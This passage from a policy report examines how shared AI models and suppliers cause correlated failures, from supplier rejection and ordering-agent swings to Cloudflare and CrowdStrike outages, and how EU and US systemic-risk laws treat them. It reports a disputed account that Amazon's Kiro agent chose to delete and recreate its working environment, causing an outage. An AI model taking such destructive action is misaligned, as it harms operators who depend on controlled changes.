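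Both papers define welfare as the total value that the choosing firms obtain, which excludes a rejected supplier's losses. The theorems therefore show that shared AI can sometimes hurt the companies that use it, which gives those companies a reason to be careful. The theorems do not estimate the harm to the companies that the AI rejects.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying from different vendors protects a market only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do so. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among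 them at random would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same developer or with the same basic design shared more mistakes. Accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when different companies had built them on different designs. If that pattern continues, better products will make fewer mistakes but have more of the remaining ones in common.

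Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is fairly close to the supplier's situation. Twenty models rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using a variety of models, around 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Part of the difference is legitimate, because some applicants may have been unsuitable.

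The result changed when each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. Successful applicants then did best under a single shared model, because the same people received several offers and could choose between them. Similarly, suppliers with high scores would be able to use competing offers from manufacturers to negotiate better terms, while those with low scores would have nobody to bargain with.

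Tests on newer models found similar overlaps. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The overlap can be expressed as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Human annotators were not fully independent either, but they scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, depending on the dataset. This comparison of models and people on the same questions is some of the most direct evidence that AI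 adds to the problem.

A correlation between pairs can still understate how often everyone is wrong at once. Suppose three buyers assess four sound suppliers and each wrongly rejects two of them:

- In one market, buyers A and B both reject the first supplier, A and C the second, and B and C the third.
- In another, all three reject the first supplier, and each also rejects one of the others.

In both markets, each pair of buyers shares exactly one mistake, so the pairwise correlation is the same. But only the second market has a supplier that nobody will buy from. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that real language models resemble the second market more than pairwise figures suggest. All 67 models failed 5.2 per cent of the 330 mathematics problems tested, while a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent or less. Because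 they all failed only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent.

These measurements come from real models, but the tasks were exam questions and short texts. Programs that rate companies often use simpler statistics on payment records, and their errors may overlap more or less than those of language models. There appears to be no documented case of many buyers rejecting a supplier because they all relied on the same faulty AI score. Such cases would be hard to find, because the supplier rarely learns its score and no buyer sees the other buyers' decisions.

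### When ordering agents react to each other

AI systems can also cause problems together without making the same mistake, if each system's decision becomes the next one's data. Researchers usually test this with stock ordering. In the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take time. Players tend to forget about goods already on the way and order more, so small changes in demand grow into large swings in orders at the factory. This is called the bullwhip effect.

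AI agents can play the game much better than people. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models with more than 100 students in 12 university classes. Older models ran up roughly twice the students' costs. Newer models beat the students without any special preparation. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 per cent lower than the students', and those of a small model called Qwen-3 4B were 77 per cent lower. With extra information and spending limits, the best setup had costs 80 per cent lower.

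Costs varied widely between runs with identical conditions. Over 30 runs, GPT-5 mini cost 3,927 on average but 8,644 in its worst run. Since its average was a third below the students', that worst run must have cost considerably more than a typical student team's. Qwen-3 4B was safer, and even its worst run, at 2,847, cost far less than the students' average. The variation between runs grew from the retailer towards the factory, and also over time, as early differences in orders changed everyone's stock. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, but a simple cap on each agent's budget reduced GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 per cent.

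*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) similarly found that teams of AI agents reproduced the bullwhip effect, but with much smaller swings than human players. Weaker models can do worse. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) gave three small models the four roles in a supply chain, and all three amplified changes in demand, often by more than a standard ordering formula did. One retailer agent repeatedly ordered nothing for several periods and then 18 or 24 units at once, although large orders saved it no money. Customers still received at least 94 per cent of what they wanted in every game.

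Amar found that when one model replayed the same games with the same customer demand, the size of the swings at some firms varied by a factor of up to 17. Comparisons based on a few runs of such tests can therefore reverse when repeated.

The closest of these experiments to a shared shock comes from Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. They placed a port between an overseas factory and an importer, who supplied a wholesaler and a retailer. The same model ran all four companies. Everyone received a warning that a typhoon had a 50 per cent chance of closing the port for three days, followed by an update that was right 70 per cent of the time. Joo and colleagues ran each chain on the same ten sequences of customer demand, with and without the warnings:

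| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Average change in cost from the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula | 593 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |
| Rule based on human players | 1,284 | −6 |

Only the importer needed extra stock, because only its deliveries passed through the port. But in three of the four AI chains, the wholesaler and retailer also stocked up noticeably. In the Sonnet chain this drew goods away from the importer, whose unfilled orders tripled when the port closed. The increases for the two Claude models are statistically clear, while those for the two GPT models could be due to chance.

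The agents still did better overall than the human-like rule. Even with the warnings, the Sonnet chain cost about 1,228 on average, less than the human-like rule cost in good weather. The experiment also doesn't show that people would have used the warnings more sensibly, because the researchers decided how the human-like rule should respond to them.

Some designs reduce the danger. Joo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jannelli and colleagues in which agents that negotiated with each other could dampen the bullwhip effect. But in a simulation by Cui and colleagues, early alerts about drug shortages more than doubled stockpiling by AI buyers while total supply stayed about the same.

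All of these results come from simulated chains with one product and a handful of firms. The best-known real case of automated decisions reacting to each other involved much simpler programs. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the two US market regulators' official inquiry, a fund's automated program kept selling in proportion to trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought and resold the same contracts among themselves, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. Researchers have since disputed how much the fund's program mattered, but the episode shows that such loops can occur outside simulations.

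### When a shared technology supplier fails

Outages provide much stronger observed evidence. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for around a fifth of all websites, and many of its customers use its bot detection, in which a machine-learning model scores each visit by how likely it is to come from a human. On 18 November 2025 a fault in this service made a large number of websites unreachable. The company's own report, published the same day, describes what happened:

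1. Engineers changed the access permissions in a database.
2. A query that listed the features, or input variables, for the bot-detection model began to return duplicates, and the resulting file doubled in size.
3. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to machines across its whole network. They refresh it every few minutes so that the model can keep up with new attacks.
4. The software that read the file could handle at most 200 features. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed and visitors saw error messages.

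At first only some copies of the file were faulty, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and all systems were back to normal after nearly six.

Some customers were still using an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero because the model had not computed one. Many companies had set their sites to block visitors with low scores, so they turned away real customers. Many organisations thus made the same wrong decision at the same moment for the same reason, which is a small observed example of the arithmetic for ten buyers.

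The model itself worked as designed, and a similar failure had already happened without one. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world:

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company sent out | Settings for detecting attacks | Input list for a bot-detection model |
| The fault | The settings called for 21 inputs and the software supplied 20 | Duplicates pushed the list over its limit |
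| The effect | Computers crashed and could not restart | Websites returned errors |
| Recovery | CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days | Nearly six hours |

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines, hospitals and banks were among those affected. The insurance company Parametrix used a model to estimate that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

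The two failures had almost the same cause. A supplier quickly sent a small file to all its customers, and the receiving software could not handle an unexpected size or format. AI may make such files more common, since a detection model needs frequent updates, but CrowdStrike's detection settings needed them too. Sending each update to a few machines first would have limited both failures. The similar cause and shared remedy support AFME's argument, at least for outages, that rules should be neutral between technologies. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains generally lack the spare capacity and clear separation between parts that would let a firm isolate a supplier's failure. That is plausible, but they do not compare AI suppliers with other technology suppliers.

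An AI company can also be the supplier that fails. On 10 June 2025 a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. ChatGPT and products that other firms had built on OpenAI's models became unreliable for hours.

### Disputed outages involving AI agents

It is harder to establish whether AI agents have begun to cause outages themselves. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a service run by Amazon's cloud business had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon disputed this account and blamed user error, specifically access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than intended. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that the outage affected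 only a cost-tracking service in one region of mainland China.

The two explanations could both be true, since an agent may have chosen a destructive action that only a human mistake made possible. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might have been less likely to consider doing so.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after problems with Amazon's online store. The Financial Times reported on an internal document that listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them. Outsiders cannot settle either dispute, because Amazon holds the detailed records. The December outage was small, and neither episode shows that agents have made failures across many organisations more frequent.

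### How concentrated AI suppliers are

The potential for correlated failure depends on how many organisations rely on the same few suppliers. Financial authorities have the best data. In a 2024 survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent already used AI. A third of all uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17 per cent in 2022. When firms named their suppliers, the three most common accounted for these shares of all the answers:

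- 73 per cent for cloud computing
- 44 per cent for AI models
- 33 per cent for data

Cloud computing was therefore far more concentrated than AI models, and firms used it heavily before the current wave of AI. The shares also show only how often firms mentioned a supplier, not how much would stop if it failed. Firms rated 62 per cent of their AI uses as having low importance for the business and only 16 per cent as having high importance. A bank can carry on without a tool for summarising documents but may have to stop payments if it loses its fraud detection.

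Those figures are two years old, and international data are thinner. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, named reliance on a few suppliers as one of AI's main risks to financial stability. In October 2025, it found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI. Their surveys used different definitions, and they had little information about which AI services are critical. The Board suggested indicators of concentration but could not yet report comparable figures for them.

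Counting direct suppliers can also miss shared dependence further up the chain. Ten manufacturers might buy supplier-scoring programs from ten different vendors whose programs all use the same language model or run on the same cloud service. The market would look diverse in a survey because each manufacturer would name a different vendor, but an error in the model or an outage of the cloud service could affect all ten.

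## What systemic-risk provisions cover

Several laws regulate "systemic risk", but they use the term in different ways. In financial law it concerns the collapse of a system, in the AI Act the capabilities of the most advanced models, and in the Digital Services Act the effects of the largest online platforms on their users and on public life. The narrow scope of Annex III would matter much less if these laws covered wrongly rejected suppliers, bad forecasts and shared outages.

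### The breakdown of a whole system

Economists developed the concept of systemic risk to explain banking crises. In the 1930s, local bank failures set off runs on other banks until the whole system was in danger. Hacker and colleagues quote Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition of systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in its parts. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz puts more weight on how one event starts a series of losses that spread between institutions or markets.

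EU law has defined systemic risk similarly since 2010, when the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor it. The definition covers disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy (the firms and households outside finance), whether or not anyone's individual rights are at stake.

Financial regulators examine a bank's connections as well as the bank itself. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, identifies the most important banks by their size, their links to other institutions, how hard their services would be to replace, their complexity and their cross-border business. Financial law does not apply to manufacturing, where similar criteria would pick out companies like the 32 riskiest firms in Hungary and leave out nearly every other supplier.

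### How the AI Act ties systemic risk to capability

In the AI Act, systemic risk concerns only general-purpose models. Article 3(65), in the European Commission's *Article 3*, sets three conditions:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
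- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because they can damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights, public security, or society in general.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer of a model through the firms that build products on it to their customers.

The market and value-chain conditions suit harm to organisations well, since an impact on the market can consist entirely of losses to companies. The capabilities condition is harder to meet, because even a very simple program can ruin a supplier or mislead control-room operators.

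Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The 2026 amendments left this threshold unchanged.

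A common rule of thumb for language models shows how high the threshold is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. By the same rough formula, training an electricity forecaster with 10 million parameters on a billion meter readings takes about 6 × 10^16, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold. The forecaster performs only one task, so it is not a general-purpose model, and the Commission could not designate it however many grids relied on it.

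Designation is more promising for a general-purpose model that many businesses use. Under Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria for designation, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But Hacker and colleagues read the Act as still requiring a designated model to present a risk that fits Article 3(65), including the link to advanced capabilities.

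The threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Raising the threshold would remove some large models from the category, but no change to it would bring in a specialist forecasting model.

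### What providers of these models must do

The four duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* apply to the provider of the model. It must:

1. evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level
3. track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities
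4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission considers the Code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues believe that following the Code creates a legal presumption of compliance, but according to the European Parliament timeline, only harmonised standards do. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for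 general-purpose models.

### Infrastructure and economic security in the Code

Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers

A provider must therefore consider whether its model could help somebody cause a blackout by attacking a power grid, but the listed risks do not include a mistaken forecast that causes the same blackout.

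Risks to infrastructure and economic security can still enter through a separate procedure:

1. The provider lists the risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. The Code's appendix gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", among them major accidents, risks to critical sectors or infrastructure, and risks to economic security.
2. It analyses each risk on the list. The essential characteristics repeat the three conditions in Article 3(65). Others are relevant but not essential, such as how fast the harm develops, how hard it is to reverse and whether it can set off chain reactions.
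3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.
4. For each of those, it develops scenarios, gathers evidence, estimates the risk, decides whether the risk is acceptable and takes further measures if not.

Signatories have to consider infrastructure and economic security in step one, but they need a full assessment only if they themselves conclude in step three that the risk is systemic. Providers have an interest in keeping their list of systemic risks short, but the AI Office receives their reports and can disagree. The statutory duty to assess systemic risks applies whether or not a company signs.

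The Code's list of possible risk sources fits the problems of the supplier and the grid operator better than its four named risks do. The list includes unreliable performance, the number of business users, and poor coordination between AI models. The chapter covers models and not the systems that other firms build with them, but providers should take foreseeable uses in other software into account. A conscientious provider could use these provisions to examine what would happen if thousands of purchasing departments relied on its model, but the Code does not oblige it to find that the danger is systemic.

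According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must report a serious incident within two days if it affects critical infrastructure. The AI Office could therefore learn that a general-purpose model had contributed to a blackout even if the forecasting software built on it was not classified as high-risk.

### The Digital Services Act's four categories

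The Digital Services Act attaches its duties to reach. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they use an advanced AI model or a simple sorting rule. The Act has no single definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues set out its four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
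- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

A company could try to rely on the fundamental rights category. The Act names several rights "in particular", which leaves room for others, and the EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. If a very large marketplace's fraud model shut out thousands of honest sellers, the sellers could argue that the marketplace should have assessed this risk. Even then, the assessment would concern the service as a whole, and a seller would need other provisions to get its account back.

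AI answers in search engines raise a similar problem. A large search engine might, for example, wrongly tell buyers that the parts supplier is insolvent. Hacker and colleagues place false statements about individuals under fundamental rights because such statements can violate personality rights. A company's reputation has weaker protection under that heading, and a false claim about one supplier has little to do with elections or public health.

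Recital 118 of the AI Act covers very large platforms that build a general-purpose model into their service. It presumes that a platform's risk management also fulfils the Act's duties for the model, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the platform assesses the model and its own service together, because a recommendation system can spread one wrong answer to millions of people.

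These provisions don't protect the dropped supplier or the grid operator, because neither the manufacturer's purchasing software nor the control-room program is an online platform.

### The case for a wider concept

Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act has misunderstood what makes a risk systemic. Research on finance and complex systems looks for danger in the interactions between components, whereas the Act looks at the capabilities of a single component. They derive four criteria from definitions in several fields:

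- **Scale and scope.** The harm affects large parts of a system.
- **Collective harm.** The damage can exceed the sum of individual losses, for example because an institution stops working.
- **Irreversibility.** At least some of the harm may be permanent.
- **Complexity.** Connections between the parts let failures spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

They then distinguish four levels at which such risks arise. The table adds how each might apply to companies.

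| Level | Example from Hacker and colleagues | Possible harm to companies |
|---|---|---|
| One widely used model or platform | A leading language model's bias spreads into hiring, lending and content moderation | The same error in many purchasing programs |
| Several models that fail together | Institutions whose models share data or designs all react alike in a market crisis | Ten buyers with different vendors reject the same sound supplier |
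| A model built into a large platform | X's chatbot Grok produces sexual images of people without their consent at scale | A marketplace repeatedly ranks honest sellers too low |
| A model built into an institution | Predictive policing directs officers according to biased past records | A lender's model shapes who gets credit for years |

The scope of Article 3(65) depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues think could have three meanings. If a category of harm must be unique to the most advanced models, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks. If the models only need to have the relevant capability, a great deal qualifies, including risks from abilities that many weaker models share, such as writing text. On the middle reading, a risk is specific if the most advanced models make it markedly more likely or more severe. They would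 prefer a broader law but conclude that the middle reading is correct, partly because the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models assume that high-impact capabilities go beyond ordinary text generation.

The middle reading has the odd result that errors are hardly a danger specific to the best models if those models make fewer of them, however much harm the remaining errors do. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3.5 invented 40 per cent of the references it gave for medical reviews and GPT-4 invented 29 per cent. They see only a narrow exception, in that an advanced model's false answers may be more convincing and so do more damage.

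A wrong supplier score is also a mistake, so the same reasoning would probably exclude it. However, Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share their remaining mistakes, so the chance that all buyers make the same mistake might not fall as fast as the number of errors. If that chance rose with capability, correlated rejection could meet the test. Nobody appears to have shown this for programs that score companies.

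The definition excludes small systems entirely. Hacker and colleagues warn that a threshold based on training compute can miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure while covering large models that few institutions depend on. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model loses its systemic-risk status when better models appear, even though its users and risks have not changed.

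They also object to the market condition, because the harm done by discrimination or misinformation is hard to express as an effect on a market. The condition is less of a problem for a ruined supplier because its losses are commercial, but it is difficult to show that they are large enough.

The framework's criteria have no numerical thresholds, so two regulators could reasonably disagree about whether a regional power cut is large enough, or a bankruptcy irreversible enough, to qualify. Its levels also do not quite fit the system that best illustrates the gap, a specialist forecasting model that a single grid operator uses. This model is not widely adopted and does not run on a platform. It comes closest to the level for models built into an institution, but the framework's examples of institutions come from government, law enforcement and finance, so a grid operator may not count as one.

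### A tier for a different danger

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that these duties were never meant to prevent grid failures or bad purchasing decisions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* refers to international concern about weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves and models that humans cannot control. These capabilities exist in a model before anybody builds a product with it. One person with access to the model might be able to cause a disaster, and the developer is the only company that can test for the capability and restrict it before release.

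The danger of a grid forecast depends on the weather data, the operator's reserves and how the control room uses the result, none of which the developer of a general-purpose model can examine. A duty on the operator or the vendor of the forecasting program would address that danger much more directly. Hacker and colleagues report a related argument by Keller and colleagues and by Kutterer that the AI Act's systemic-risk label is a precaution under uncertainty, not a response to an identified threat to a system's stability.

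This explains well why the duties stop where they do. It is less convincing as a full account of the legislature's concerns, because the same recital mentions disruptions of critical sectors, economic security and chain reactions that could affect an entire city or field of activity. It also does not show that another law covers cases outside the tier.

Hacker and colleagues accept that a legislature may limit the duties to certain models, for instance to spare small firms or to concentrate enforcement where the danger is greatest. They object to the Act presenting such a limit as part of the definition of systemic risk. If the EU adopted their definition but kept a compute threshold for the duties, the small forecasting model would legally present a systemic risk, but its provider would still have none of those duties.

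### Supervising suppliers that many banks share

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, follows the financial meaning of systemic risk much more closely. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that DORA covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, and outside firms that sell them technology such as cloud computing, software or data analytics. The three European financial supervisors designate some of these suppliers as critical, and only those come under direct EU oversight, each with a lead overseer.

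When deciding whether to designate a supplier as critical, the supervisors consider how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important the institutions that rely on it are, whether those institutions use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The supervisors began with the registers in which financial firms must record their technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Suppliers could respond before the final decision (Morgan Lewis, 2025).

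The supervisors published a list of 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, it includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology firms. Overseers can examine how such a supplier manages risk, reports incidents, uses subcontractors and protects its systems. Subcontracting matters because ten vendors may all run on the same cloud service. Overseers can only recommend changes, but if a supplier refuses to make them, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of that supplier.

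Specialist AI developers may be the next companies to come under direct supervision. At a discussion of DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that they expect this, citing the financial industry's growing dependence on outside technology (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026; Seyfferth, *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, 2026). Because this reason does not depend on the size of a model's training run, a company with a modest model that every insurer used could come under supervision before one with a huge model that no insurer needed.

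Early evidence supports the concern about suppliers, though the evidence is not specific to AI. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) reports that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures recorded in the supervisors' first annual report. How much the overseers can achieve is less certain. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that risk managers have doubts because the list includes some EU subsidiaries of American groups, and control over the cloud providers themselves could remain limited.

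DORA also does little about a model that works normally but gives the wrong answer, because it exists to keep technology running and data secure. The overseer would have a clear interest in a shared credit model going offline, but if the model wrongly rejected sound companies, the mistake would mostly be a matter for banking supervisors, who care far more about loans that banks should have refused than about loans they should have made.

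### Deaths and property damage in California and New York

Two American states regulate the most advanced models by the size of the disaster they might cause. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", and they must report critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to either of these results in a single incident:

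- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The second threshold makes no distinction between a person's property and a company's, so in this respect the law is not person-centred. But the model must also have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a serious crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

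New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December, subject to amendments modelled on California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk.

These conditions exclude ordinary mistakes, even expensive ones. The faulty CrowdStrike update cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, far above the financial threshold. If a frontier model had written that update under an engineer's supervision, neither law would treat the result as a catastrophic risk, because it involved no weapon, crime or loss of control. (Lost revenue may not count as property damage either.) Neither law would cover a blackout that killed 60 people after a bad forecast, for the same reason. Both would cover an attack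 on the grid that a model launched on its own initiative.

The words "single incident" also make it hard to cover correlated rejection. Suppose a shared program wrongly shuts 100 suppliers out of the market, and each loses €200,000 in sales a week. Together they lose more than €1 billion in a year, but through thousands of separate decisions. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report, and no duty to report near misses.

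### Twenty other jurisdictions

Most jurisdictions have no company that builds the most advanced AI models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined what twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, had adopted or drafted by 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on systemic-risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and serious-incident reporting.

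Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, and eleven have some in all four. Only five have more than one provision in every area. Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, so the AI Act's systemic-risk tier, though narrow, goes further than anything else in the sample.

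These percentages are based on counts of provisions, and one binding law can matter more than a dozen strategies. The mapping is a working paper and leaves out the United States and China. Even so, it shows that in most places a company harmed by AI can expect little from rules on models.

Binding duties, where they exist, usually fall on organisations that use or buy AI, on platforms, or on firms that a regulator already supervised for other reasons. Four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than the rules on general-purpose AI. This arrangement could work for decisions about companies and infrastructure, because an energy regulator can question a grid operator about any forecast, whether or not AI produced it. It helps the car parts supplier less, because no regulator supervises how car manufacturers choose suppliers.

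### Three cases under each regime

Three versions of the earlier examples show how the provisions differ in practice:

- **Rejection by many buyers.** Ten manufacturers buy scoring programs from different vendors. All ten programs run on the same advanced general-purpose model, and all reject a sound supplier that makes a part nobody else makes.
- **A bad grid forecast.** A specialist program predicts a surplus of electricity when there will be a shortage. Other things go wrong as well, and a region loses power.
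- **A shared outage.** A company that runs a widely used AI model goes offline for a day, and so do the products that thousands of organisations have built on it.

| Regime | Rejection by many buyers | Bad grid forecast | Shared outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial definition of systemic risk | No, unless the damage threatens the financial system | No, with the same exception | Only if it threatens the financial system |
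| AI Act duties for systemic-risk models | Doubtful, because the error must be specific to advanced capabilities | No, because the program is not general-purpose | The provider has duties, but probably none about staying online |
| Digital Services Act | No | No | No, unless a very large platform fails in a way that fits one of the four categories |
| DORA | No | No | Yes for financial customers, if the supplier is on the critical list |
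| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No, unless a cyberattack or loss of control by the model caused it |
| Mapped jurisdictions outside the EU | No binding duty to evaluate the model | No binding duty to evaluate the model | No binding duty to evaluate the model, though sector rules may apply |
| Framework of Hacker and colleagues (a proposal) | Yes, if it happens to many suppliers | Probably, though the levels fit poorly | Yes, if enough institutions depend on the model |

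Rejection of a supplier by many buyers is the harm most likely to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act. The model's provider would have to consider economic security when listing risks, and losing a part that nobody else makes could stop production at firms in several countries. That might satisfy the conditions on the market and the value chain. The provider could still argue that weaker models make the same mistake more often, that the vendors chose what data to use, and that the manufacturers decided to trust the scores. Even if the AI Office disagreed, it would deal with the provider, and the supplier would not receive an explanation or a review of its rejection.

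The AI Act's systemic-risk duties would not apply if the programs were ordinary statistical models, as many scoring programs are, even though ten identical models of that kind would harm the supplier just as much.

No provision on systemic risk covers the grid forecast, although it threatens the most people of the three cases. Sector and resilience law require the operator to prepare for a power failure but set no standard for the forecast. If the operator used an advanced general-purpose model, the model's provider would have to consider critical infrastructure when compiling its list of risks, but could reasonably conclude that forecasting electricity demand is not a capability specific to the most advanced models.

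An outage is almost the opposite of the danger that the AI Act's model duties address, since an offline model cannot help anyone build a weapon. The duty to protect the model from cyberattack would matter if hackers had caused the outage. But a faulty update, like the one that disrupted OpenAI's services in June 2025, is an availability problem, and availability appears in neither Article 55 nor the Code's four named risks.

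DORA addresses the failure of a shared AI supplier, but only for the financial sector. If a bank and a car manufacturer lost the same AI service at once, DORA would already have required the bank to record the contract and plan for the supplier's failure. If the supplier was designated as critical, an EU overseer could also ask how it tests its updates. The manufacturer would benefit from any resulting improvement, but DORA does not task any authority with asking on its behalf.

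## What each proposed change to the rules would cover

DORA lets EU authorities oversee a technology supplier because many organisations depend on it, but only in the financial sector. Of the proposals that could help in other sectors, some would extend the AI Act, while others would rely on existing law or give the affected companies rights of their own.

### Adding uses to Annex III

The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act, without a new law from the EU legislature. Article 7(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, allows this under two conditions. The provider must intend the system for use in one of the eight areas already in the annex. The system must also pose a risk of harming health and safety or adversely affecting fundamental rights that is at least as great as the risk from systems already listed.

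| Possible new use | Within an existing area? | Harm of the right kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting for a power grid | Yes, critical infrastructure | Yes, because a power cut can endanger life |
| Scoring companies for credit | Arguably, essential private services | Doubtful, unless people suffer as a result |
| Choosing between companies as suppliers | No | Doubtful, for the same reason |

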